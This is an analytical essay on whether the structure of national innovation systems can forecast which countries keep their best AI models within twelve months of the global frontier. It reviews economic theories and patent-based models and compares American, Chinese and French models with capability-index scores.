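# Forecasting which countries can sustain frontier AI from the structure of their innovation systems

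## National innovation systems and the outcome to be forecast

A national innovation system is the network of organisations and rules in a country that together create, import, adapt and spread new technology. It includes firms, universities, government laboratories, investors and patent offices. Economists developed the concept in the 1980s to explain why some countries kept up with the technological leaders while others fell behind. The same question now arises about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given date. American and Chinese firms build nearly all such models. Whether the structure of innovation systems can predict which countries will keep building them depends on what counts as part of the system, and on defining the outcome precisely enough that a forecast can turn out wrong.

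### From Friedrich List to a comparison of fifteen countries

The earliest version of the idea of a national innovation system appears in the German economist Friedrich List's *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). The German states trailed Britain in industry, and List disputed Adam Smith's case for free trade between unequal partners. Most readers remember him for advocating tariffs.

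The modern concept is much younger and appears to have been first used in writing in *Technological Infrastructure and International Competitiveness* (Freeman, 1982). Christopher Freeman, a British economist, wrote the paper for an expert group at the OECD, the organisation of rich industrial countries, and credited colleagues at Aalborg in Denmark with the phrase "national system of innovation". One of them, Bengt-Åke Lundvall, had the paper reprinted in 2003. In his foreword he stressed that Freeman drew less on List's support for tariffs than on his call for governments to build infrastructure and invest in "mental capital".

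Freeman began with export patterns that contradicted trade theory. In the 1960s and 1970s, Japan and Germany gained export share while their relative prices and labour costs rose, and Britain lost share while its costs seemed to improve. Economists had expected countries with lower prices and costs to win export markets. Freeman turned to Michael Posner's 1961 theory that a country that introduces a new product can export it until others learn to make it, so the advantage lasts as long as this "imitation lag". Luc Soete later compared 22 OECD countries across 40 industries and found that differences in innovativeness helped to explain export performance in 70 percent of the product groups, at the usual level of statistical significance.

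Such studies work industry by industry, so they do not explain why a country pulls ahead in many industries at once, or why so few of the countries that try to catch up succeed. Freeman observed that by the time followers have mastered today's imported technology, the leaders have moved on to newer technology. He attributed these differences between countries to how a whole country organises its science, education, finance and industry. He applied this explanation to Japan in a 1987 book, and his account of Japanese strengths amounted to a prediction. In 1993 the American economist Richard Nelson published a comparison of fifteen countries, including the United States, Japan, Denmark, South Korea and Brazil.

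By then the concept had several definitions, which differed on what a national system includes. Freeman in 1987 described a network of public and private bodies whose work and dealings with one another "initiate, import, modify and diffuse" new technologies. The last three verbs can apply to technology invented elsewhere, so a country that buys foreign machines and uses them well has a working system. Lundvall, who studied Danish suppliers and their customers, wrote of "elements and relationships" in the "production, diffusion and use of new, and economically useful, knowledge", a definition that includes users as well as inventors. The elements must be "either located within or rooted inside the borders of a nation state", so a foreign company's laboratory in the country counts.

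Nelson defines the system more narrowly, as a set of institutions "whose interactions determine the innovative performance" of "national firms". Read strictly, this definition excludes foreign laboratories. In 1995 the British economist Stan Metcalfe gave government an explicit place, defining the system as institutions that contribute "jointly and individually" to new technology and form the framework in which governments make innovation policy. Because of the word "individually", one strong organisation can count even if its links to the rest of the country are weak.

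Nelson's wording is also a problem for forecasters. If the system is whatever determines innovative performance, no result could count against the theory, because someone can always pick a feature of the successful country and call it the cause. Freeman's definition avoids this by describing what the network does without specifying how well it does it. Even so, a forecaster has to choose the structural indicators (measurable features such as research spending or venture capital) before the outcome is known.

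### What it takes to train a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later stage, the developer rewards good answers, often on mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. Before all this, the developer does many smaller trial runs to decide which designs to train at full scale.

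The work needs researchers and engineers who can design those trials and keep a run going across thousands of chips. It also needs compute, the processing capacity that chips, data centres and electricity provide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that the Chinese firm DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its V3 model of December 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about twenty times larger.

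Frontier AI also needs capital, because the spending comes long before the income. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that the Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, while investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026. Finally, it needs an integrating firm to hire the people, reserve the chips, raise the money and decide what to train next.

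A Japanese case shows why the firm belongs on the list. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that Japan's public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, and that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 on the H800, a chip of the same generation. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips suggests that Japan could in principle repeat V3's final run on a public machine in about 19 days and own a model of late-2024 quality. That figure excludes the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run, and the machine alone can supply neither those experiments nor a successor to V3. The paper makes a related distinction between a national supercomputer, a private training cluster and a commercial cloud region.

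Any of the four inputs can be a bottleneck, meaning that more of the other three cannot make up for a shortage of it. Compute is the obvious candidate at present. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China.

### What it means to sustain frontier AI

France shows why one good model is a poor test of whether a country can sustain frontier AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI fixed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In the scores that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, Mistral Large 2, which the French firm Mistral released in July 2024, has 127.5. It came out three and a half months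 after the first model in the world to reach that level. The gap grew to eight months for Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, and to sixteen months for Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026.

The 2024 lag is uncertain. The frontier had barely moved for a year, so given the uncertainty in Mistral Large 2's score, the model could have been anywhere from one to sixteen months behind. But a forecaster who had asked in 2024 only whether France could produce a near-frontier model would probably have recorded a success, and would have learned little about France's position in 2026.

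The months in these comparisons measure the capability lag, which is the time between the world's best model reaching a level of performance and a given country's best model reaching it. It is Posner's imitation lag with test scores in place of exports. A country sustains frontier AI if it keeps this lag under a ceiling for longer than a single lucky release could explain. A ceiling of twelve months and a period of three years are workable.

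In symbols, let F(t) be the highest score that any model in the world has reached by date t, and C(t) the highest score that a model belonging to the country has reached by then. The country is within the limit at date t if

C(t) ≥ F(t − 12 months).

A country's best model today has to be at least as good as the world's best model of a year ago. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026. This did not change any other country's result that day, because the score to match was still the world's best of November 2025, about 150. France was already below that score. The other countries had until 9 November 2027 to reach 174.

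The lag grows between releases. On 15 July 2026, China's best model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, about seven months behind. The next day the Beijing firm Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to a little over four months. By 1 September it had grown back to six months because no Chinese model had yet passed Kimi K3. Anyone who quotes a lag without a date can therefore choose a flattering or an alarming figure. Checking the lag at the end of every quarter removes most of this freedom, and counting a country as having failed only after two consecutive misses keeps a late test result or a small revision of the index from determining the outcome.

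At the current pace, three years is enough to cover several generations of models and probably one or two generations of chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record-holder appeared about every eight weeks. At that rate, three years would bring about twenty records.

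The twelve-month ceiling is more of a judgement. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. A six-month ceiling would have excluded China, the clear runner-up, for much of that time. A two-year ceiling would include France today, although its best model was 19 points below the best American one when it came out, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A twelve-month ceiling would have excluded China when its lag was longest, which seems right because Chinese firms were still catching up then.

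### Which country a model belongs to

As a basic rule, a model belongs to the country where the company that ultimately controls its developer has its headquarters. This is uncontroversial for Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral, but three kinds of case are harder.

The first problem is how to count foreign-owned laboratories. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is in California, and Epoch AI lists its models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Gemini 3 Pro set a record on the index in November 2025, which put Britain at the front of the field that month under joint listing. If models are counted by ownership, Britain has had nothing close. Lundvall's phrase "located within" supports counting the laboratory as British, while Nelson's "national firms" supports counting it as American. Ownership is the better guide for forecasting staying power,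 because Alphabet provides the money and chips and can move the next project to another continent. But this rule hides Britain's strength in researchers, so a forecaster should separately record laboratories that a country hosts but does not control.

A second difficulty arises when a firm trains its model on rented computers abroad. The model still counts for the firm's country, because renting is a form of the importing that Freeman included in his definition, and few countries could pass a test that required domestically made chips in domestic data centres. A foreign government can cut off the supply, but the firm's next models will then be late and its lag will grow. The three-year period therefore makes a stricter rule on location unnecessary.

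A model derived from an open-weight model should count for the country of the original, unless the second developer carried out most of the total training computation. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download them, train them a little further and release the result under a new name. In July 2023 the American firm Meta published Llama 2-70B. Two days later the British company Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a further-trained version that scores 116.8 in Epoch AI's data, against 113.6 for the original. Counting Stable Beluga 2 as a British model would have put Britain ahead of Meta within two days, even though Stability AI had built on Meta's model.

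That last condition is hard to check because many developers no longer disclose how much computation they use. The rule also allows a less visible kind of borrowing, in which a firm trains its own model from scratch on text generated by another company's model. A country whose laboratories relied on this would still satisfy the rule, even if it stayed a few months behind the leader and could never replace it.

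### Who was at the frontier in late 2026

American firms held all the top places. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October.

China was second. The most direct official estimate of its lag comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The nine benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and developers could not have trained on two of the tests. The table compares this estimate with lags calculated from Epoch AI's scores of 1 September. Its ranges show how each lag changes when the model's score moves to either end of Epoch AI's 90% interval. They somewhat understate the uncertainty because the frontier models' scores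 are held fixed.

| Model | Country | Released | Measure | Lag at release | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | 3 to 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | Epoch AI | 8½ months | 5 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | April 2026 | Epoch AI | 16 months | 12 to 16 |

The two measures agree closely on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and much of the apparent dispute over whether China is four or eight months behind comes from comparing different models at different dates. But the measures do disagree about which Chinese model was the most capable. CAISI called V4 the most capable up to that time, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores higher on Epoch AI's index and was only five months behind. Epoch AI warns of one possible reason. Some evidence suggests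 that developers of open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese models, tune them harder to public benchmarks, and the index would then understate how far they trail the closed American models.

Tests of particular skills support that caution. Axios covered the release of Kimi K3 under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the model did draw level on some measures. It beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that it trailed the strongest American models in cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's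 JavaScript engine, it never achieved full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity as of October.

Percentage differences in score are a worse guide to the gap between countries than months, because they depend on where the makers of a scale happened to put zero. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that only 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models, and described this as near parity. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K3 was about 3% below Claude Fable 5, the best American model of that summer, but it was still more than four months behind.

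There is much less evidence for countries other than these two. France's Mistral is the strongest European developer on the index when Google DeepMind is counted as American. The data had no newer Mistral model by 1 September 2026, so the French lag had grown to about twenty months, well outside the limit even on the most generous reading of the score. The United Arab Emirates appears through its Falcon models, the latest of which dates from May 2024 and was far below the frontier even then. South Korea, Japan and India do not appear. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks, so a missing country may have models that few people have tested, and neither measure gives a lag in months for South Korea. When scoring a forecast, it is still reasonable to count a missing country as outside the limit, because evaluators quickly test models that look close to the frontier,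 as the seven days between Kimi K3's release and the government assessment suggest.

Under a twelve-month limit, the United States and China both qualify on Epoch AI's figures and on CAISI's, and neither evaluator has shown any other country to have a model that is close. Under a six-month limit, whether China qualified would have depended on the evaluator and the week.

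## Which national features are supposed to predict technological success

A theory that predicts technological success from national structure should explain why the United States and China met the twelve-month limit in late 2026 and why Britain, France, Germany and Japan did not. Economists and political scientists have proposed several such theories, each linking a kind of country to the kind of technology it should be good at. Most of them appeared between 1987 and 2008, before large language models existed, so a forecaster has to infer what they imply about frontier AI. But their age also means that nobody could have adjusted them to fit today's ranking.

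### Mission-oriented and diffusion-oriented countries

In *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), the OECD economist Henry Ergas sorted seven rich countries by the aims of their technology policy. He called the United States, Britain and France "mission-oriented" because their governments chose a few large goals, usually connected with defence, and paid a small number of big firms to reach them. He called Germany, Switzerland and Sweden "diffusion-oriented" because they put more weight on apprenticeships, technical standards and shared laboratories, which help many firms keep up with new technology. Government spending on research and development (R&D) in the early 1980s separates the two groups fairly well.

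| Country | Ergas's group | Defence share of government R&D spending, 1981 | Share of public R&D money going to the most research-intensive industries, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mission | 54% | 88% |
| Britain | Mission | 49% | 95% |
| France | Mission | 39% | 91% |
| Sweden | Diffusion | 15% | 71% |
| Switzerland | Diffusion | 12% | – |
| Germany | Diffusion | 9% | 67% |
| Japan | Mixed | 2% | 21% |

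Japan fitted neither group. Its ministries agreed broad goals with industry but left the work to competing firms, while 195 regional laboratories helped smaller companies adopt new methods. The government also ran some centralised programmes for mainframe computers, telephone exchanges and aircraft. Ergas judged their results poor, though the country did far better in videotape recorders.

Ergas matched these groups to phases in the life cycle of a technology. In the emergence phase, firms try many rival designs and most of them fail. In the consolidation phase, they settle on one design and improve it along a few dimensions, and performance rises fastest. In the maturity phase, the easy improvements have run out and substitutes appear. He thought the American system suited emergence, the Japanese system consolidation and the German system maturity. France also aimed at emergence but lacked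 the resources to run enough experiments.

The American advantage came largely from the number of firms with laboratories and the mobility of scientists and engineers. More than 15,000 American firms had R&D laboratories, against about 1,500 in France and 800 in Britain. Each year 2 to 3 percent of American scientists and engineers moved between universities and industry, compared with well under 0.5 percent in France. German and Swiss industries tended to make decisions collectively, which made it hard to abandon an old technology. Researchers attached to the Swiss watch and German machine-tool industries knew that electronics would change their products, and even contributed to the technology. But switching would have upset the structure of the whole industry, and both industries lost a large part of their market to Japanese firms before they acted. The German machine-tool makers later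 won some of it back.

Applied to AI, this scheme can explain either a Chinese or an American lead, depending on which phase the forecaster thinks frontier AI is in. For several years developers have improved one broad design, the text-predicting network, partly by giving it more compute. That looks like consolidation, which should favour a country resembling Japan in the 1980s, and China is the nearest match. Ergas attributed Japan's success partly to good information about foreign technology, cheap access to the results of American research and open export markets, and Chinese AI firms have enjoyed something similar. But the later practice of training models by rewarding correct answers opened up a new line of experiment, which looks more like emergence and should favour the United States.

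The predictions are firmer for the follower countries. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland should not be near the frontier in either phase, and France should be able to enter the field but struggle to keep up. Mistral's growing lag since 2024 fits the prediction for France.

However, France's trouble may have more to do with its size than with its type of technology policy. Ergas regarded scale as the great American advantage and described technology policy as "a facilitating rather than explanatory factor", because Britain and France pursued policies much like the American ones with worse results. The label "mission-oriented" therefore predicts little by itself. The number of capable firms, the mobility of researchers and the supply of risk capital are more promising indicators. Ergas also asked whether the Japanese system would keep working once Japan reached the frontier and had no other country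 to follow, and a forecaster could now ask the same about China.

### Liberal and coordinated market economies

In *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Peter Hall and David Soskice shifted attention from technology policy to how firms find workers, money and partners. Meelen, Herrmann and Faber (2017) summarise the argument in *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies*. In a liberal market economy such as the United States, firms can hire and dismiss people quickly, so workers acquire skills they can take elsewhere. Shareholders watch the share price and favour projects with a high possible return. Both conditions encourage radical innovation, meaning products that break with what came before. Under the theory, these countries should therefore specialise in fields such as biotechnology and information technology.

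In a coordinated market economy such as Germany, strong unions and employment law keep people at the same company for longer, so they learn its products in depth. Banks, suppliers and employees have a say in how the company is run and prefer safer projects. Industry associations let competitors agree on technical standards. These conditions suit incremental innovation, the steady improvement of products such as cars and machinery.

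Hall and Soskice supported the theory by comparing the fields in which Americans and Germans took out patents in 1983–84 and 1993–94. With only two countries, the effect of being a liberal market economy can't be separated from the effect of being the United States. In *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004), Mark Zachary Taylor tested the prediction on several decades of patents from many more countries. He also counted how often later patents cited each one, reasoning that inventors build on radical inventions more than on minor ones. The predictions failed, because the evidence for them depended heavily on including the United States, and the other liberal economies did not show the predicted tendency toward radical innovation.

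Later work supported part of the theory. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, used more measures of radicality and compared countries industry by industry. They agreed that the claim fails as a general rule but found that it holds in a substantial number of industries. Meelen and colleagues then separated three things that Hall and Soskice had treated as one. They found that the theory could account for the fields in which countries patent. It explained their exports poorly, perhaps because multinational firms often do research in one country and manufacture in another, and it hardly explained whether a country's inventions are radical or incremental.

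That last result is less surprising because inventions in a high-tech field can still be incremental. Meelen and colleagues cite a study by Castaldi and Los that classed only 5.75 percent of biotechnology patents as radical, compared with 2.76 percent for motors, engines and parts. Hall (2015) has himself since called the framework contested.

For frontier AI, the theory implies that the United States should lead and that Britain, Ireland and Australia should do better than Germany or Austria. The first prediction is right, but the second has the same problem as Taylor's test. Once the United States is excluded, and Google DeepMind with it, no liberal market economy has a model within the twelve-month limit. The strongest remaining Western developer is in France, which has never fitted either type well. The theory does not cover China, because Hall and Soskice wrote about the developed democracies.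 Easy hiring and deep share markets may still help an AI laboratory, but a forecaster should measure them directly rather than infer them from the type of economy.

### Matching the organisation to the technology

Kitschelt (1991), in *Industrial governance structures, innovation strategies, and the case of Japan*, proposed that success in a sector depends on whether the country's usual way of organising industry suits the sector's technical properties. The theories described so far treat a country as good or bad at broad classes of innovation. Kitschelt thought this too coarse, because the same country usually has both successful and failing sectors.

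He took two of these properties, coupling and complexity, from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Coupling is how closely the parts of a system depend on one another, and so how hard it is to stop the process or put the equipment to another use. Complexity is how hard it is to foresee how the parts will interact. Nuclear power is tightly coupled and complex, so it needs large organisations and often public money. Small, flexible firms can do well in software, which is complex but loosely coupled, since a team can reuse its tools on the next program and the investment in any one product is limited.

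This explains national strengths and weaknesses that a simple ranking would miss. Japanese firms excelled at mass production, where engineers can improve a known process step by step, but made slower progress in jet aircraft and advanced software. France did best in technologies that depend on the government to develop and buy them. Kitschelt linked the United States' success in fields as different as entertainment, finance, microelectronics and aerospace to the variety of ways its regions organise business.

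Frontier AI is hard to place in this scheme. It is certainly complex, because developers cannot predict how a trained model will behave. As software it ought to be loosely coupled, but training runs are now very expensive. However, the owner can use the same chips for the next model or rent them out, whereas a half-built nuclear reactor cannot be reused in this way. Kitschelt had a similar problem with biotechnology. He suspected that parts of genetic engineering were tightly coupled, because new organisms needed long and expensive safety tests, and he noted that large drug companies had bought many of the small firms that could not pay for them.

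If AI has moved in the same direction, small independent laboratories should increasingly need the backing of a giant company, a very large group of investors or a state. That would favour the United States and China over countries that only have good start-ups. It might also favour France over Japan, given France's record with large state-backed projects. These expectations fit the ranking of late 2026, but they depend on a classification made when the ranking was already known. Kitschelt acknowledged that Perrow's scheme did not fully resolve how to measure coupling or decide where a technological system ends, and he presented the article as a source of hypotheses rather than a rigorous test.

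### Spreading a technology and producing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the only one of these theorists who wrote with modern AI in mind. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, rather than which states introduced them first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity. These technologies raise a country's productivity only when people throughout the economy know how to apply them. The most important national feature is therefore what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce a wide base of competent engineers.

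Ding uses Japan to illustrate his argument. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that Washington feared in the 1980s that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did not. Ding's explanation, according to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, is that the United States had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. It could therefore put computers to work across the economy, which Japan did less well despite making excellent hardware. By the same reasoning, Ding expects the United States to gain more from AI than China. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* adds that China's capacity to spread technology is much weaker than most accounts suggest.

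This prediction concerns national power and has little bearing on the capability lag. A country can rent access to a foreign model, or download an open-weight one, and use it in every hospital and factory without training its own. Such a country could do very well by Ding's standard and still fail the twelve-month test in every quarter. Conversely, China could stay within six months of the frontier for a decade while American firms made better use of AI, much as Japan led in electronics without overtaking the American economy.

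Benefiting from AI and building the best models are linked in some ways. Wide use at home brings in revenue that can pay for the next training run, and a large engineering profession gives laboratories more people to hire. But AI firms also sell abroad, and a frontier laboratory needs a fairly small number of exceptional researchers more than it needs a competent engineer in every company. Ding's indicators should therefore carry much less weight in a forecast of who will build the best models than in a forecast of who will benefit from AI.

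### What a system does

Other researchers gave up trying to match types of country with types of technology and started from a particular technology instead. Marko Hekkert and colleagues in the Netherlands published a list of seven "functions" in 2007, and Anna Bergek and colleagues in Sweden published a similar scheme the next year. Researchers use both schemes to check whether the people and organisations around a technology are doing what it needs to grow. On Hekkert's list, entrepreneurs have to experiment, and somebody has to develop knowledge and spread it. Firms and governments have to choose which directions to pursue, create a market, supply money and staff, and win public acceptance.

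The advantage of comparing countries by function is that different structures can perform the same one. American venture capitalists and a Chinese city government can both fund a laboratory, so an analyst need not rate China lower for having fewer venture capitalists. For frontier AI, the approach implies that a country will fall behind if any essential function is weak, however strong the others are. Activities can therefore be bottlenecks, as inputs can. Japan's public supercomputer, for example, supplies compute but not the experiments to run on it.

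The drawback is that functions are much harder to separate from the outcome than structures are. Investors valued Z.ai so highly partly because it already had strong models, so an analyst who scored China highly for supplying capital would partly be measuring success and then using it to predict success. Analysts also often judge how well a system performs each function by interviewing experts, who already know which countries are ahead. The approach is probably most useful for explaining why a country with plenty of chips and graduates still has no frontier developer. It is less useful for forecasting three years ahead, unless the analyst fixes the measures and thresholds at the start.

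### Whether the framework can fail, and whether the nation is the right unit

The objection that Nelson's definition can explain any success after the fact applies more widely. The Swedish economist Charles Edquist argued that writers on innovation systems used basic terms such as "institution" in different senses, did not say where a system's boundaries lay, and made few definite claims about cause and effect. Fu and Qiao (2026), in *Innovation systems and evolutionary economics*, draw on a 2007 article by Lundvall to reply that the approach's strength is that it accepts the complexity of real economies, whereas standard economics assumes fully rational people and markets that settle into balance.

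That is a reasonable defence of the framework as a way to study history, but it does not help a forecaster much, because a richer description only adds to the features one can pick from. Fu and Qiao's own contribution makes this difficulty clearer by comparing an innovation system to a set of genes that can produce different bodies in different surroundings. They observe that in China, large state companies built the high-speed railways under close government direction, while private firms such as DeepSeek developed AI with the state mostly in the background. If one national system can produce both arrangements, knowing the system does not tell us which will appear in the next technology. Fu and Qiao attribute the difference partly to AI being "relatively asset-light", but that description fits frontier AI poorly now that compute is such an obvious constraint.

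The narrower theories are more useful to forecasters than the framework as a whole because they are easier to test. Hall and Soskice predicted which countries should produce which innovations, and Taylor found that their general rule was wrong. Ergas's scheme could also be tested and shown wrong if someone stated in advance which phase a technology was in, and so could Kitschelt's if researchers first agreed on how to measure coupling.

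Another objection is that the nation is the wrong unit, because knowledge and firms cross borders. Nelson himself called the word "national" problematic, since aerospace and pharmaceuticals rely on different institutions within one country. Even in 1982, 17 percent of the scientists and engineers employed in the United States were born abroad, as Ergas noted. Some German biotechnology firms also got around the limits of their home institutions by hiring and raising money abroad.

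In a 2015 book that Fu and Qiao build on, Xiaolan Fu links technological success to an open national innovation system. She still analyses countries, but counts foreign sources of knowledge, multinational companies and returning students as parts of a country's system. China, for example, had no high-speed trains in 2004, when it signed technology agreements with Alstom, Siemens, Bombardier and Kawasaki. The first line opened in 2007, and within a decade the network reached 24,000 kilometres, two-thirds of the world total. Between 1978 and 2022, more than eight million Chinese students went abroad, and about six million had returned by 2021.

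The openness was selective, since China blocked Google, Facebook and other American services, officially for political and security reasons. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grew large without having to compete against them at home, and Alibaba went on to build some of China's best AI models. On this account, a country catches up when it can learn from abroad and has domestic firms big enough to use what it learns. European countries could also learn from abroad but did not shelter their internet companies in the same way, which may help explain why France has one notable AI developer and no company like Alibaba to fund it. That explanation was also made after the fact, and South Korea or Japan might be a better test.

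Fu and Qiao are right that borders still matter. They matter for AI because governments issue visas, license chip exports and decide which foreign companies may sell to their citizens. Another government can therefore cut off something an open system depends on, a weakness that a list of domestic institutions would not reveal. For each country, a forecaster needs to record how much of each input the country has, which inputs come from abroad and who could withhold them.

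## Turning national structure into numbers

To turn a list of a country's inputs and foreign suppliers into a forecast, researchers have to choose indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them, combine them into one figure and compare that figure with what countries went on to achieve. Their choices at each step can change the result.

Scaling can reverse a ranking, even though it seems the most harmless of these choices. Prabhakar and colleagues cite figures from Stanford's AI Index for private AI investment in 2024: $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. If the American total counts as 100, China scores 9 and Britain 4. On a logarithmic scale that starts at $100 million and adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase, China scores 65 and Britain 54. Investment per person was about $320 in the United States, $65 in Britain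 and $7 in China, which puts Britain ahead of China. Totals are the better choice for frontier AI because a training run costs as much in a small country as in a large one. The best-known forecast from a national innovation index nevertheless used figures per person.

### Weights estimated from patents

Experts can choose the weights by judgement, or researchers can estimate them from past results. Furman, Porter and Stern (2002), in *The determinants of national innovative capacity*, estimated them. They defined innovative capacity as a country's ability to produce and commercialise, over the long term, technologies that are new to the world. Their starting point was an equation that growth economists use for the production of ideas. They added features from Nelson's work on national systems and from Michael Porter's work on industrial clusters, which are groups of related industries that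 supply and compete with one another:

Ȧ(j,t) = δ(X(j,t), Y(j,t), Z(j,t)) × H(j,t)^λ × A(j,t)^φ

Here j is the country and t the year. Ȧ is the flow of new technologies, H is the labour and money devoted to research, and A is the stock of knowledge that researchers can draw on. X stands for policies and resources that help every industry, such as education and patent law. Y is the environment for innovation inside the country's clusters, and Z is the strength of the links between the clusters and the common resources. The function δ turns X, Y and Z into a multiplier for research productivity. The exponent λ measures how strongly output responds to research effort, and φ measures how strongly it responds to existing knowledge. Earlier discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive, and harder if φ is negative because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

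Because the terms multiply, an improvement in one of them is worth more in a country where the others are high. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which researchers can fit to data by ordinary regression:

ln Ȧ(j,t+3) = year effect + country effect + δ_X·X + δ_Y·Y + δ_Z·Z + λ·ln H + φ·ln A + ε

The last term, ε, is the part of the outcome the model does not explain. X, Y and Z appear without logarithms because most of their indicators are percentages or survey scores. Some versions of the model replace the country effect with a measure of national wealth.

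The sample covered the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve Western European countries from 1973 to 1996. The outcome was the number of patents the US patent office granted to each country's inventors three years after the date of the inputs. Foreign patents are expensive, so companies tend to apply only for inventions they expect to make money from. Americans applying at home don't face the extra expense of a foreign patent, so the count left out individual American inventors, and the model adjusted separately for the United States.

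Furman, Porter and Stern (2000), in *Understanding the Drivers of National Innovative Capacity*, give these estimates for their preferred version, based on 347 combinations of country and year:

| Term | Indicator | Increase | Associated change in patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GDP per person | 10% | +8% |
| H | Scientists and engineers | 10% | +9% |
| H | R&D spending | 10% | +3% |
| X | Share of GDP spent on higher education | 1 percentage point | +15% |
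| X | Protection of intellectual property (executives' rating, 1–10) | 1 point | +22% |
| X | Openness to trade (executives' rating, 1–10) | 1 point | +6% |
| Y | Share of R&D that industry funds | 1 percentage point | +1.6% |
| Z | Share of R&D that universities perform | 1 percentage point | +0.9% |

The 2002 paper's figure is the same for intellectual property, lower for education (11%) and higher for openness (10%). The paper found no clear effect of venture capital, which counts against Ergas's emphasis on risk capital. However, venture capital varied little outside the United States, and many countries there had other sources of risk capital.

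The model explains more than 99 percent of the variation in patents, mostly because large countries have more researchers and more patents. The number of scientists and engineers alone explains 89 percent. The policy, cluster and linkage indicators also contribute, but much less than the overall fit suggests. After Furman and colleagues had allowed for wealth, research staff and R&D spending, these indicators explained a little over a quarter of the remaining variation.

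The policy estimates also rest mainly on differences between countries. When Furman and colleagues gave each country its own constant, so that only changes within a country over time counted, the industry and university shares lost statistical significance and the estimated effect of openness turned negative. They point out that the shares change slowly and that the openness ratings covered only a few years. Still, a forecast of who will catch up depends on whether a country will patent more if it raises its share of industry-funded research, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that countries with a large share patent more.

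Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. Furman and colleagues quote the economist Zvi Griliches's warning that "not all inventions are patentable, not all inventions are patented". They add that patent counts understate innovation in countries like Italy, which is strong in industries that patent little, such as textiles, and favour countries with large drug industries, such as Switzerland. Patent counts are a worse measure for frontier AI, because developers keep many of their training methods secret and the counts cannot show whether a country's best model is ten or twenty months behind the leader.

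### The countries that caught up

Follower countries are the harder test for such a model, because a leader's inputs and results are usually both high already. Furman and Hayes (2004), in *Catching up or standing still?*, fitted a similar equation to data from 23 countries between 1978 and 1999. They used it to predict each country's patents per million people from its inputs, then grouped the countries by how that prediction changed over time. The United States, Switzerland, Germany, Japan and Sweden stayed at the top. Britain and France were among eight countries in the middle. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Ireland and South Korea started low and on average passed the middle group by 1999. South Korea's predicted rate in 1978 was less than one patent per million people.

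To find out what had changed, Furman and Hayes split the prediction into an investment part (research staff, R&D spending and GDP per person) and a policy part (education, openness and the sources and location of research). The policy part differed fairly little among the leading, middle and rising groups, but the investment part differed a great deal. The leaders began with more than twice the investment level of the middle group, and the rising countries went from near the bottom to above the middle. South Korea's R&D spending per person grew by 5,570 percent but was still below the median in 1999. Furman and Hayes concluded that becoming a leader requires both good policies and ever larger spending on research and people.

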